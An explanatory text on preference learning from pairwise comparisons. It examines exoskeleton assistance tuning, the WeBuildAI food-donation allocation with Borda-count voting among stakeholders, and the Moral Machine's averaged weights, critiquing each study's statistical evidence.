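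This held-out test put new questions to people whose earlier answers had been used to fit the weights, so it supports the claim that 25 comparisons can predict a person's later choices. It is weaker evidence that people need different weights, because the second interview compared the individual weights with the standard measure, which nobody had fitted to any answers. In the first interview, the researchers did use a shared set of weights based on the pilot, and most participants agreed with it only 40–60% of the time, but on different questions. A better test would fit one set of weights to forty participants, use it to predict the forty-first participant's choices on the same 15 applications, and compare the score with that of the individual fit. Presumably nobody in the study wanted a larger change for its own sake, so their disagreements were probably more like (2, 1) against (1, 2)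 than like opposed weights.

In the interviews, participants also described limits that no set of weights can express. One refused any option that required a credit score above 780, which would take years of on-time payments. Another ruled out a rise in income of more than 20%. Choudhury and colleagues therefore proposed a two-stage model, in which people first discard the options they find too demanding and then compare the rest by their own weights. They report that it predicts choices with 84% accuracy, based on 27 correct predictions in the 32 scenarios, out of 369, in which the participant found both options acceptable. The 95% interval is 68% to 93%, and the researchers warn of overfitting because they derived the model from the same interviews.

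## Eight people choosing how a hip exoskeleton assists them

Participants in the loan study only had to imagine their options, but someone comparing two settings of an exoskeleton, a motorised frame that adds force to the wearer's own movements, has to walk with both before answering. Each comparison takes time and effort, so researchers try to learn a person's weights from very few answers. Only one person wears the device at a time, so the settings can be fitted to each wearer. But a manufacturer still has to choose a default setting, which suits everyone only if wearers want roughly the same thing or don't have strong preferences.

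Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, fitted weights to the preferences of eight healthy people on a treadmill. Their device has a motor at each hip. In every gait cycle, from one heel strike to the next by the same foot, it pushes the thigh backwards once (extension) and forwards once (flexion). Three features describe each push, making six in all: the peak torque (turning force), the time of the peak as a percentage of the gait cycle, and the rise time (how long the torque takes to reach its peak).

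A computer generated 40 random torque profiles within fixed ranges. For each comparison, participants walked for 20 seconds with one profile, 5 seconds without assistance and 20 seconds with another profile, and then said which they preferred. Twelve comparisons took nine minutes of walking, plus the time to answer. The utility was a weighted sum of the six features. The choice model was a softmax, which makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its utility. With two options, the softmax reduces to a logistic curve.

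### Updating the weights by sampling

Like Bıyık's robots, the program keeps a probability distribution over the weights and updates it after each answer. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the answers so far is easy for any single w, but doing so across the whole distribution is harder, because a grid with 20 values for each of six weights has 64 million points.

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm takes a random walk through the weights instead. It starts at some w, proposes a nearby w′ at random, and divides the product at w′ by the product at w. If the ratio is above 1, it moves to w′. If the ratio is 0.3, it moves with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays at w. Either way, it records its position and repeats. After thousands of steps, the number of recorded positions in each region is roughly proportional to the region's probability, so the positions form a sample from the distribution.

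For example, with the three answers about the robot and the cup and a normal prior with λ = 1, scaled to equal 1 at zero, the product is 0.125 at w = (0, 0) and 0.162 at (0, 1), so the walk always accepts a move from the first to the second. If the next proposed move is to (1, 3), the answers become much more probable (0.61 instead of 0.27), but the prior makes such large weights so improbable that the product falls to 0.004, and the walk accepts the move only about one time in 40.

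A sample like this also shows how certain the sign of a weight is. If a weight is positive in 95% of the recorded positions, the probability that the person wants more of that feature is about 95%, given the model and the prior. Two people's weights are clearly opposed if 95% of one person's positions are above zero and 95% of the other's are below. Ramella and colleagues instead show that the weights stabilized over the 12 comparisons. This is weak evidence that the weights are right, because each new answer is a smaller share of the total and usually moves the estimate less, even if the model is poor.

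### Choosing the next pair

The 40 profiles form 780 pairs, but a participant can try only 12 pairs. A choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, and many pairs would give far less, so the program uses what it has learned to pick each pair. The software came from a library that Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh describe in *APReL* (2021).

Some questions are uninformative even though the program can't predict their answers. Suppose that weights of +2 and −2 on peak torque look equally likely for a new walker. If two profiles differ by one unit of torque, the walker will pick the stronger one 88% of the time under the first weight and 12% under the second. The program's prediction is therefore 50–50, and the answer would help it tell which weight is right. Its prediction is also 50–50 for two nearly identical profiles, but that answer would reveal almost nothing. Bıyık and colleagues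 report that volume removal, an early method based on asking unpredictable questions, often presents users with very similar options.

A better rule subtracts the part of the uncertainty that comes from the walker. Let H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), the uncertainty in bits of a choice with probability p. The expected information from a question is

H(average of p) − average of H(p),

where both averages run over the sampled weights. For the pair that differs in torque, this is H(0.5) − H(0.88) = 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits. For the nearly identical pair, both terms are 1 and the result is 0. The rule therefore favours questions that the program can't predict but the walker can answer easily. The program looks only one question ahead, because finding the best whole sequence would take far too much computation.

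The library also has rules for finding the best option quickly without learning all the weights, and Ramella and colleagues do not say which rule they used. The choice matters for comparing users, because a rule that concentrates on each user's likely favourites can find a good profile while leaving the weights uncertain.

Choosing questions actively also makes testing harder. The program selects questions whose answers it can't yet predict, so its accuracy on them will be lower than on ordinary pairs. A fair held-out test needs some extra questions that the program did not choose for their difficulty.

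### What the eight walkers chose

Ramella and colleagues' results table gives an average flexion peak time of 17.2% of the gait cycle and an average flexion rise time of 58.3%. Both values fall outside the allowed ranges, which were 55–65% and 10–20%, respectively. The two rows were evidently swapped, and the table below corrects this. Its last column gives the standard deviation expected if the settings were drawn at random from the allowed range.

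| Feature | Allowed range | Average final setting | Standard deviation across the eight | Standard deviation of random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension peak torque | 5–8 Nm | 6.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Extension peak time | 10–20% | 10.9 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Extension rise time | 10–20% | 15.7 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Flexion peak torque | 5–8 Nm | 6.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Flexion peak time | 55–65% | 58.3 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
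| Flexion rise time | 10–20% | 17.2 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

All eight walkers ended with an early extension peak, near the bottom of the allowed range. This is the study's clearest result and would be very unlikely by chance, but the range may have been too narrow. Some walkers might have preferred a peak at 5% while others might not, and the study could not have detected such disagreement below 10%.

The other five features varied about as much as random draws would. This could mean that the walkers had diverse preferences, as Ramella and colleagues conclude, or that the 12 answers gave the program little information about these features.

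A second round of comparisons helps separate the two explanations. Each participant compared their preferred profile with versions that had the torques changed by 2 Nm or the timings by 7% of the gait cycle. Most participants consistently chose their own profile, but four of the eight did not when the rise times changed. Ramella and colleagues suggest that people care less about rise time once the height and timing of the peak are right. If so, preferred rise times would vary widely because some walkers hardly noticed them, and a single default would suit those walkers well enough.

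One pattern points to real differences in rise time. Three walkers who spent about equal time with the foot on the ground and in the air ended with short extension rise times, while the walker who spent the largest share of the cycle with the foot on the ground ended with a long one. But a pattern might have appeared in any of six features. Even if those three people had the three shortest rise times of the eight, there is about a one in five chance that at least one of six unrelated features would put them together at one end.

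The study's power measurements suggest that all eight participants may instead have wanted the same thing, a push in time with their own stride. The motor adds power when it pushes in the direction the leg is already moving and takes power out when it pushes the other way. For every participant, the chosen profiles wasted a smaller share of power on average than the rejected ones. Because people stride differently, the same preference would produce different favourite timings, and possibly opposed weights on the timing features. To test this, one could add wasted power as a seventh feature, fit its weight to seven of the walkers, and check whether it predicts the eighth's choices. If it did, a single shared objective could give each person a different profile.

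### Six weights from twelve answers

Someone who picks the better option 88% of the time gives at most 0.47 bits of information per answer, or about 5.6 bits in 12 answers. Identifying the best of 40 equally likely profiles takes 5.3 bits. Learning the signs of six weights takes 6 bits, and learning their sizes would take more. Twelve answers may therefore be enough to find a good profile for someone, but they are too few to determine six weights, so much of the remaining information must come from the prior.

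Another problem with the linear utility is that, as with the mini-golf robot, its best point lies at a corner, here a profile with every feature at its minimum or maximum. Several of the average settings in the table lie well inside their ranges, but this is weak evidence against a linear utility. The program could choose only from 40 random profiles, which are unlikely to include one close to a given corner. For someone who cares equally about all six features, the best of 40 random profiles lies on average only about three quarters of the way along each range.

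The second round of comparisons is better evidence. Under a linear utility, if adding 2 Nm makes a profile worse, removing 2 Nm must make it better. A participant who tried both changes and rejected both could not have had a linear utility over that span. So if participants tried both directions, a more successful validation is stronger evidence against the linear model used to find the profiles. However, some of the changes went outside the fitted ranges, and the utility might be nearly linear within those ranges. Ramella and colleagues list the linear assumption among their study's limitations.

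People also tend to stop in the middle when they adjust the settings themselves. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 11 people used a thumbstick to set four timings of a hip exoskeleton. With a linear utility, they would have kept moving each timing in the same direction until they reached a limit. For three of the four timings, the average favourite was at the centre of the range the group explored. An even split between the two ends would give the same average, but each person explored only about half of that range, so the controls must have allowed many of them to go further than they chose to.

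### Utilities without weights

A Gaussian process can represent a favourite in the middle because it has no weights. It treats the utility of every setting as unknown and assumes in advance that similar settings have similar utilities. The assumed correlation between two settings is usually

k = exp(−distance² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ, the length scale, controls how quickly the similarity fades. When someone picks one setting over another, the estimated utility of the chosen setting rises relative to the rejected one, and the neighbours of each tend to move with it.

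Suppose a walker compares peak times of 10%, 15% and 20% and prefers 15% to both others. In a linear fit, preferring 15% to 10% raises the weight on peak time, and preferring 15% to 20% lowers it by the same amount. The weight stays at 0 and the model predicts indifference, however often the walker repeats the two answers. A Gaussian process can represent a preference for the middle setting. Suppose its correlation between neighbouring settings is 0.6, which makes the correlation between 10% and 20% about 0.13. With a prior variance of 1 and the logistic choice model, the two answers give a 58% probability that the walker will choose 15% over 10% next time. If the walker gives each answer five times, the probability rises to 73%.

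In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) used this approach with three people in an exoskeleton that moves both legs. They varied step length, step duration, and how far the pelvis tilts sideways and forwards or backwards, giving 1,750 possible gaits. They wanted to learn each user's utility over all acceptable gaits, whereas earlier work had looked for the user's favourite. They therefore chose each new gait for the information it would provide, and avoided gaits that the model predicted the user would find unsafe or very uncomfortable. After each gait, the user rated it very bad, bad, neutral or good, and could also compare it with the previous one.

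All three users strongly disliked gaits with the least pelvis roll and the least pitch, but they disagreed over step length and step duration. A search for favourites alone could have missed this agreement, because it would have spent few trials on bad gaits. A designer can therefore remove the disliked gaits for everyone and leave step length and duration adjustable.

Each map comes from only 30 trials, which covered less than 2% of the possible gaits. In ten further trials per person, most predicted ratings were within one category of the user's rating. This test is easy to pass, because a model that always predicted "neutral" would miss by more than one category only when the user answered "very bad", and the researchers excluded gaits they expected to get that rating. The disagreement over step length and duration is therefore plausible but not firmly established.

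Without weights, an analyst has no signs to compare but can compute the correlation between two people's utilities over the same options. A correlation near 1 means they rank the options similarly, and one near −1 means they rank them in roughly opposite order.

### Preferences that change with speed and load

Ramella and colleagues tested everyone at 1.1 metres per second, so the weights they fitted describe what people want at that speed. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026) examines how a person's preferences change with the conditions. Six people used an ankle exoskeleton at three walking speeds, trying 101 settings at each. Six people, three of whom had also used the ankle exoskeleton, used an elbow exoskeleton for lifting under five combinations of load and prior tiring exercise, trying 26 settings under each.

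On average, people preferred stronger ankle assistance with an earlier peak when walking faster, and stronger elbow assistance when lifting heavier loads. Each person also tended to have similar preferences under similar conditions. Two people who would agree at any given speed may therefore have different weights, or even weights with opposite signs, if one answers while walking slowly and the other while walking fast. Mixing speeds for a single person could also make consistent answers look noisy.

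Baek and colleagues compared three ways of using one person's answers. The first fits each condition separately. The second combines the answers as if they all came from the same condition. The third adds the condition to the Gaussian process as another input, so an answer at 1.25 metres per second also informs the estimate at 1.5, but has less influence on estimates at speeds further from 1.25. This resembles partial pooling, except that it shares answers between one person's walking speeds instead of between people.

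They fitted each model to only five settings per condition and measured its correlation with a reference utility fitted to all of the person's answers in that condition. They also tested how well the models predicted answers not used in the fit, where participants could prefer either setting or report a tie. The table converts those prediction scores into the geometric mean probability that each model gave to the person's actual answer.

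| | Ankle: correlation with reference | Elbow: correlation with reference | Ankle: probability of actual answer | Elbow: probability of actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each condition separate | 0.644 | 0.476 | 43% | 36% |
| Conditions merged | 0.644 | 0.392 | 42% | 37% |
| Nearby conditions share answers | 0.720 | 0.526 | 44% | 37% |

Sharing answers improved the correlations by a useful amount. Separate fits would have needed about eight settings per condition for the ankle and six for the elbow to match sharing with five. Sharing improved predictions of real answers much less, and in the elbow study the merged model predicted slightly better than the one that shared answers. All three elbow models were barely better than a blind guess, which gives each of the three possible answers a probability of 33%. The predictions deserve more weight than the correlations, because the correlations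 are measured against reference utilities that are themselves estimates from a model.

With more data, sharing lost its advantage in the elbow correlations, and by 20 settings per condition the separate fits were slightly ahead. The comparison was lopsided by then, because those 20 settings were most of the 26 used for the reference. But in simulations where preferences in different conditions were unrelated, sharing lowered the correlation with the true utility by 0.12 on average.

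### Would one default setting do?

Developers often test a personal setting by asking the user to compare it with random ones. In *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (2023), 13 people each tuned four settings in fewer than 50 comparisons, then preferred the result to random settings 88% of the time on average. According to the University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station*, a neural network trained on earlier users' preferences ranked the candidates, and the new user chose among the top-ranked ones. The 88% therefore reflects both the preferences people share and each user's own choices.

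In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used no data from earlier users. Five people tuned six settings of a hip exoskeleton in 20 comparisons, with a Gaussian process modelling their preferences. They preferred the resulting assistance profiles to random ones 90.7% of the time. At 1 metre per second, the final profiles' peak torque in one direction ranged from 2 to 8 Nm between users and trials, and occurred between 5% and 25% of the way through the gait cycle. The profiles also changed with walking speed.

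High scores against random profiles show that the tuning found a good profile, but a well-chosen default might do just as well. The score also depends on how bad the alternatives are. Liu and colleagues found that users picked their own profile less often when the random one resembled it.

A difference between two people's favourite settings also doesn't show how much either would lose by using the other's. In the study by Schäfer and colleagues, favourite timings differed by up to 22.5% of a stride. Yet moving a timing by up to 8% of a stride from a person's favourite had no significant effect on the energy they used to walk. Many of the 11 participants could therefore have shared a setting without using much more energy. Comfort might have suffered, but the researchers measured only energy in this part of the study.

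Ramella and colleagues could have looked for shared weights by running a leave-one-subject-out test on the 96 answers they already had. A more direct test would be to have each walker compare their own profile with those of the other seven, which would take about five minutes of walking per person. If people chose their own profile about half the time, the personal fits would have added nothing. If they nearly always chose their own, no single profile from the group would suit the others. If most people liked one profile as much as their own but one or two firmly rejected it, that profile would make a good default, and the researchers would know who needed a different one.

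## A food charity's donors, drivers, recipients and staff

Unlike an exoskeleton, which a manufacturer can tune to each wearer, a food donation can go to only one place. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, takes surplus food from shops and caterers, picks an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and posts the trip on an app for a volunteer driver. On a busy day, one employee had to place more than 100 donations. Staff often chose what was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

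*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year's work with the charity on an algorithm that recommends a recipient for each donation. Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so keeping trips short favours recipients who need the food less. The researchers asked the people involved how to weigh distance against need. Participants judged where a donation would do the most good, whereas the exoskeleton wearers judged their own comfort. A utility function here therefore represents someone's view of what benefits society.

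### Eight factors and 23 models

The eight factors came from earlier interviews. Seven describe the recipient: travel time from the donor, number of clients, the clients' access to fresh food, the median income and poverty rate of their neighbourhood, weeks since the last donation, and number of donations in the past three months. The eighth is the type of donation, either common (bread and produce) or uncommon (meat, dairy or prepared food). Lee and colleagues left out each organisation's type and address, which might have prompted assumptions about its clients' race, age or gender.

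The 23 participants were three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. A couple who answered together counted as one volunteer, so their model was fitted to two people's joint answers. In a first session of about an hour, each participant answered 40–50 randomly generated comparisons while thinking aloud. Thirteen later answered another 50–100.

Lee and colleagues fitted a linear Thurstone–Mosteller model, which assumes normal noise, to each person's answers. Both recipients in a comparison are competing for the same donation, so the donation's type cancels out of the difference d, and no number of answers can determine a weight for it. Donation type can only change how much the other factors matter. Participants who cared about it therefore got two sets of weights, one for common and one for uncommon donations, each fitted to about half their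 answers.

Models more flexible than the linear one predicted worse. Several participants liked medium-sized organisations best. Adding squared features captured this but slightly reduced accuracy on answers kept out of the fit. Accuracy kept falling as the researchers added higher powers and products of the factors. With seven factors, a full fourth-degree model has 329 weights, far too many to fit from 100 answers. Decision trees also did worse than the linear model.

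### Learned weights against written rules

Participants could also write their own rule by giving points to different levels of each factor. Fifteen people did this and stayed for the rest of the study. Before the next session, 14 of them answered the same 50 new comparisons, which tested both of their models.

| | Learned from comparisons | Written by the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy | 56% | 68% |
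| Highest accuracy | 94% | 92% |
| Average of the 14 | 83% | 78% |
| More accurate model for | 10 people | 3 people |

The two models tied for the remaining person. This is a proper held-out test, but it favours the learned models because their training questions had the same form as the test ones. Many participants had also updated their learned model after writing their rule.

The written rules predicted answers better than the learned models for three of the five volunteers tested. For V5, the learned model got 28 of 50 answers right, which is compatible with guessing, while the written rule got 40, so V5's new answers were fairly predictable and the learned model had missed the pattern. Lee and colleagues noticed that learned models did poorly for people who said they had applied their rules inconsistently. Writing a rule may also have changed how people answered afterwards, which would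 raise the rule's score on a later test.

Participants then compared graphs of their two models, labelled only X and Y, and went through every test question on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten of the 15 chose the learned model. Four of the other five preferred their written rule because it balanced the factors better and ignored those they thought irrelevant. A learned model might, for example, score larger organisations steadily higher when the participant didn't think size should count that way.

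### Is predicting someone's answers the same as representing them?

The fifth, R2, directed a shelter and food pantry. His learned model matched 45 of his 50 answers and his written rule only 38, but he chose the rule. He thought policy should follow from principles, and he trusted neither his case-by-case answers nor a model built from them.

The 90% score measures agreement with answers that R2 himself didn't fully stand behind, so it is weak evidence that he chose wrongly. Still, on 12 of the 50 questions his rule sent the food to the organisation he had turned down when he looked at the two side by side. Either the rule or his answers were wrong in those cases, and an accuracy score can't show which. The best available check is to show the person the conflicting cases and ask. When Lee and colleagues did this, R2 kept his rule.

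F3, who worked for the charity, faced a similar conflict but chose her learned model over her written rule. The rule emphasised income and poverty, while the model emphasised travel time and the date of the last donation. She chose the model because she thought those two factors mattered most in practice. The comparisons had made her think about daily operations, and writing the rule had made her think about ideals. Other participants said the comparisons felt emotional because they brought real organisations to mind. The weights people give can therefore depend on how they are asked, even when they answer sincerely.

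Held-out accuracy is the right test for a model that only has to predict what someone will pick next. But these models were going to vote on thousands of donations in people's names, so it also matters whether each person accepts the reasons behind the votes. R2's learned model was highly accurate but did not have R2's informed approval.

However, people may not be able to write down what they want. In *How to Capture Human Preference*, De Witte, Taets and colleagues (2025) had an expert tune a robot that pushes a block to a target. The expert first wrote a cost function that gave a weight of 0.1 to the time taken, 1 to the final distance from the target, and 1 to the abruptness of the robot's sideways movements. When the expert began choosing between real pushes, it became clear that gentle movements mattered much more than these weights implied, and speed much less. The researchers changed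 the weights to 0.035, 7.5 and 11, which cut the weight on time relative to abruptness about thirtyfold.

The new cost function still failed to match many of the expert's choices, though rarely for the pushes it scored best. One reason seems to be a missing feature. None of the function's three terms penalised a large correction at the end, so a slow push that needed one still scored fairly well. A Gaussian process gave this push a poor score and matched the expert's choices better overall, but it had been fitted to those same choices, so the comparison favours it. De Witte and colleagues report no test on comparisons kept out of the fit. When they used the learned cost to tune the robot again, the expert's opinion of the resulting pushes matched its predictions. The evidence comes from one expert and one task.

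Research on everyday choices gives more reason to trust written rules. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people reported how much weight they had given each attribute of the options. The average correlation between these reports and the weights fitted to their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies, higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. The charity's written rules, which averaged 78% accuracy, also suggest that people know a good deal about their own preferences. When the two models conflict substantially, there is reason to consult the person again before choosing between them.

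### Where the stakeholders disagreed

Lee and colleagues report no opposed weights, but readers can't check for them because they print no individual weights with their signs. They describe the disagreements only in words. Everyone favoured poorer neighbourhoods and those with worse access to food, and travel time was among the top three factors in every group's average model. Staff gave travel time and the last donation much more weight than anything else, whereas donors, recipients and volunteers spread their weight fairly evenly over all the factors except size. These weights differ in magnitude, like the (2, 1) and (1, 2) in the earlier robot example.

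The only reported disagreement about direction was over the size of the recipient organisation, with some participants arguing for larger organisations and others for smaller ones. Even the staff were split, some putting mid-sized organisations first and others larger ones. A linear fit could give opposite signs to two people who prefer the same middling size but saw different pairs, just as it could for two people with the same favourite middle speed. Participants also gave size less importance than the other factors, so even a real disagreement would rarely have decided where a donation went.

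The group models could have hidden a split between people who preferred large organisations and people who preferred small ones. The researchers scaled each person's weights and averaged them within the group, so opposite preferences would cancel out.

Fourteen participants had answered the same 50 questions, so the researchers could have run a better check by counting how often each of the 91 pairs of people agreed, without fitting any model. They could also have run a leave-one-subject-out test, but they report neither.

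Even without numbers, the models showed that some assumptions were wrong. Staff had expected volunteers to care most about short trips, but volunteers' models ranged from one dominated by travel time to one that weighted travel time and need equally. This made one staff member wonder whether the charity had been hearing mainly from the volunteers who complained. One volunteer, V6, was troubled that staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, the factors that mattered most to her. She still considered the algorithm fair but trusted the charity less.

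### One ranking from 23 models

For each donation, every participant's chosen model ranks all the eligible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings, so the charity never had to agree on a shared set of weights. With m recipients, the first in each ranking gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. The recipient with the most total points comes first in the combined ranking.

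The Borda count avoids one problem with adding up utilities. Doubling all of a person's weights leaves their ranking unchanged, so nobody gains influence by answering more consistently or having larger fitted weights. But the Borda count also relies on an assumption about how to compare people, because each step down a ranking lowers an option's score by one point, whether the person barely cares about the difference or cares a great deal.

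All but one of the participants thought that some groups should have more say than others. On average, their suggestions gave staff 46% of the voting power, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Even the donors gave their own group the smallest share or a share tied for smallest. Each group's share is divided equally among its members. With three staff members, eight recipients and six donors, one staff member's model has about five times as much influence as one recipient's and eight times as much as one donor's.

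Suppose a donation could go to a pantry in a comfortable area near the donor, a shelter in a very poor area across the city, or a housing authority that falls between them in both distance and poverty. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that everyone in a group ranks the three the same way.

| Group | Votes | Ranking, best first | Pantry | Housing authority | Shelter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Pantry, housing, shelter | 92 | 46 | 0 |
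| Recipients | 24 | Shelter, housing, pantry | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| Volunteers | 19 | Housing, shelter, pantry | 0 | 38 | 19 |
| Donors | 11 | Shelter, housing, pantry | 0 | 11 | 22 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **92** | **119** | **89** |

The housing authority wins, although only the volunteers rank it first. If each of the 23 participants had one vote instead, the shelter would win with 34 points to the housing authority's 29 and the pantry's 6. The staff's extra votes therefore send the food to their second choice, the housing authority, instead of their last, the shelter.

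Such compromise winners were common in practice. The software showed staff the 12 highest-scoring recipients, and often none of the 12 was any group's first choice. Seven participants asked to see those first choices as well. A staff member still made the final decision, and nearly all the participants wanted this.

Opposed weights can cancel out in a Borda count. Suppose three organisations differ only in size, and half the votes favour larger ones while the other half favour smaller ones. The largest and smallest organisations each get 2 points per vote from one half and 0 from the other, and the middle one gets 1 point from every vote. All three tie, so size has no influence on the result, just as it would have none in a pooled fit to an evenly split group.

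### How the list of options and errors in the models affect the vote

A Borda score depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose the list also includes a second pantry, next door to the first and slightly worse in every way, so everyone ranks it just below the first. The first pantry now gets 192 points, the housing authority 173, the shelter 143 and the second pantry 92. The first pantry moves from second place to first, although nobody has changed their mind about the original three, because the staff now rank two options above the housing authority instead of one.

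The list of available recipients changes with each donation, because some are closed and others can't take certain foods. Each recipient still gets one number, so the charity has a single objective for each donation. But two recipients can swap places in the ranking when a third opens or closes, so no fixed set of weights on the factors can reproduce that objective in general.

The researchers chose the Borda count partly because it tolerates errors in the predicted rankings. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, a paper inspired by the charity. They assumed that each model returns its owner's true ranking with random errors, and that it is more likely to swap options close together in the ranking than options far apart. If two options' average scores differ enough, the chance that errors reverse their order falls exponentially as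 the number of voters grows.

Rules that follow majority votes between pairs lack this protection. Suppose there are 40 options and 100 people. 54 people rank A first and B second, and the other 46 rank B first and A last, so a majority prefers A to B. If the models order neighbouring options correctly 90% of the time and never confuse the first with the last, only about 49 models will rank A above B, and the majority will switch to B. The Borda count puts B first with or without these errors, by 3,846 points to A's 2,106 when there are none. It is stable in this case because it ranks B above A even though most people prefer A, so the proof is a reason to use Borda only for someone who already accepts how it balances preferences.

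Averaging over many voters cancels random errors but not shared ones. If several people prefer medium-sized organisations and all their models are linear, the models may misrank the same recipients in the same direction. Because three models hold nearly half the voting power, random errors also cancel only about as well as they would among 12 equal voters. Kahng and colleagues put the models' average accuracy at about 90%. That is somewhat above the 83% on the 50 new questions, though both staff models in that test scored 92%.

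Ignoring how strongly people feel can also lead to a choice with lower total utility. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) considers voters whose rankings follow an extension of the logistic choice model. It proves that the best option's total utility is at most β(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β) times the Borda winner's. This bound is about 2 for β = 1 and about 10 for β = 10, so the guarantee weakens as voters become more consistent. A noisy voter often reverses a slight preference but seldom a strong one, so the votes carry some information about strength. That information is lost when voters are perfectly consistent, because they rank the options the same way whether their preference is slight or strong.

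### Compromises that use the size of utilities

An organiser can combine utilities directly instead of turning them into ranks. *Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) proposes a general framework in which each stakeholder has a reward function scaled from 0 to 1, and a compromise function picks an action. One such function, maximin, picks the action that gives the worst-off stakeholder the highest reward. Another, proportional fairness, picks the action with the largest product of all stakeholders' rewards.

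In one of their examples, a bank can grant a loan, offer a smaller one or refuse. Suppose the rewards for the bank and the applicant are (0.3, 1.0) for the full loan, (0.5, 0.5) for the smaller one and (0.6, 0.1) for a refusal. Maximin picks the smaller loan, because its lowest reward is 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the full loan and 0.1 for a refusal. Proportional fairness picks the full loan, because the product of its two rewards is 0.30, compared with 0.25 for the smaller loan and 0.06 for a refusal.

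The two functions also respond differently to the scale of the rewards, which pairwise comparisons don't determine. If we double all the bank's rewards, maximin switches to the full loan, but proportional fairness picks the same action as before because the products all double too. Proportional fairness therefore doesn't require anyone to decide how large one person's utilities are relative to another's. It does require a zero point for each person, which comparisons don't supply either.

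Vineis and colleagues' software chooses among the compromise functions by scoring them on measures such as accuracy, profit and fairness, using weights that the user sets. The disagreement is then about the weights, and someone has to decide who sets them. For their experiments, the researchers wrote the rewards themselves and added some random noise. The results show how the framework behaves when the rewards are known, but provide no evidence about rewards learned from real people.

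### Five months of past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the combined algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity had placed between March and August 2018, with 380 eligible recipients. They compared its choices with the staff's actual choices and with random ones. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 if one recipient gets them all.

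| | Staff | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations | 68 | 42 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median neighbourhood income | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Random choices gave a Gini index of 32. The algorithm spread the food more evenly than the staff had, sent it to poorer areas and still shortened the typical trip. It could improve on both need and distance because the staff had not carefully traded one off against the other. Lee and colleagues attribute the staff's uneven distribution partly to their tendency, when busy, to think of organisations they had used recently.

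In the simulation, recipients had to be open and able to handle the type of food. In practice, staff also had to find an organisation willing to accept the donation and a volunteer willing to drive, so some of the algorithm's advantage might disappear in real use. The researchers planned to study real use next.

The results also can't show that the charity needed 23 separate models. Any model that gives priority to recipients who have waited a long time will spread donations more evenly, and everyone already agreed that poorer areas should come first. A single set of pooled weights, or the staff's three models alone, might have produced nearly the same results. Running those alternatives on the same 1,760 donations would have shown how many decisions depended on giving the other groups a vote.

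Giving stakeholders a vote was unusual. According to the OECD's *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system’s entire lifecycle*, a review of 80 participatory AI projects found that the vast majority only consulted people about narrow details. Even at 412 Food Rescue, the people who ate the food had no vote. The charity didn't have their contact details, and the researchers thought these clients knew too little about how the service worked, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. The researchers couldn't tell from the 50 test questions or the Borda scores whether the clients would have weighed the factors differently.

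## The Moral Machine: averaging the weights of 1.3 million people

The food charity's 23 participants knew the service well and answered dozens of questions each. The Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016, reached far more people but got far fewer answers from each. It shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, but someone dies either way, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018) used 18,254,285 comparisons to fit a set of weights for each of 1,303,778 visitors. They then averaged those weights into a single set that could make the choice for a car.

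Their system collects comparisons, learns each visitor's weights, summarises everybody's weights as one set, and, in a final step called aggregation, uses that set to pick an outcome when a crash is about to happen. The summary is needed because a car can't run 1.3 million models in a split second. The system would act only if the car could not avoid the dilemma and the law did not dictate an outcome.

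The individual models are linear with normal noise, like the charity's. Twenty of the 23 features count the characters of each type in a group, such as men, pregnant women, female doctors, criminals and dogs. Two more record whether the group's members are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally, illegally or with no signal. The last is the total number of characters. No feature records whether the car has to swerve, so the weights can't represent a preference for staying on course.

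### Fourteen answers for 23 weights

The average visitor answered 14 comparisons, about one session on the website. According to *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), a session has 13 dilemmas. Two focus on each of six contrasts (women or men, young or old, fit or unfit, high or low status, humans or pets, more lives or fewer), and one is completely random.

Each answer gives one difference vector d, so 14 answers constrain the weights in at most 14 of 23 dimensions. The weights can change in the other nine or more without affecting how well they fit the answers. One of these dimensions would stay unconstrained no matter how many answers a person gave, because the total number of characters is the sum of the other 20 counts. Adding 1 to the weight on the total and subtracting 1 from the weight on each of those counts changes no prediction.

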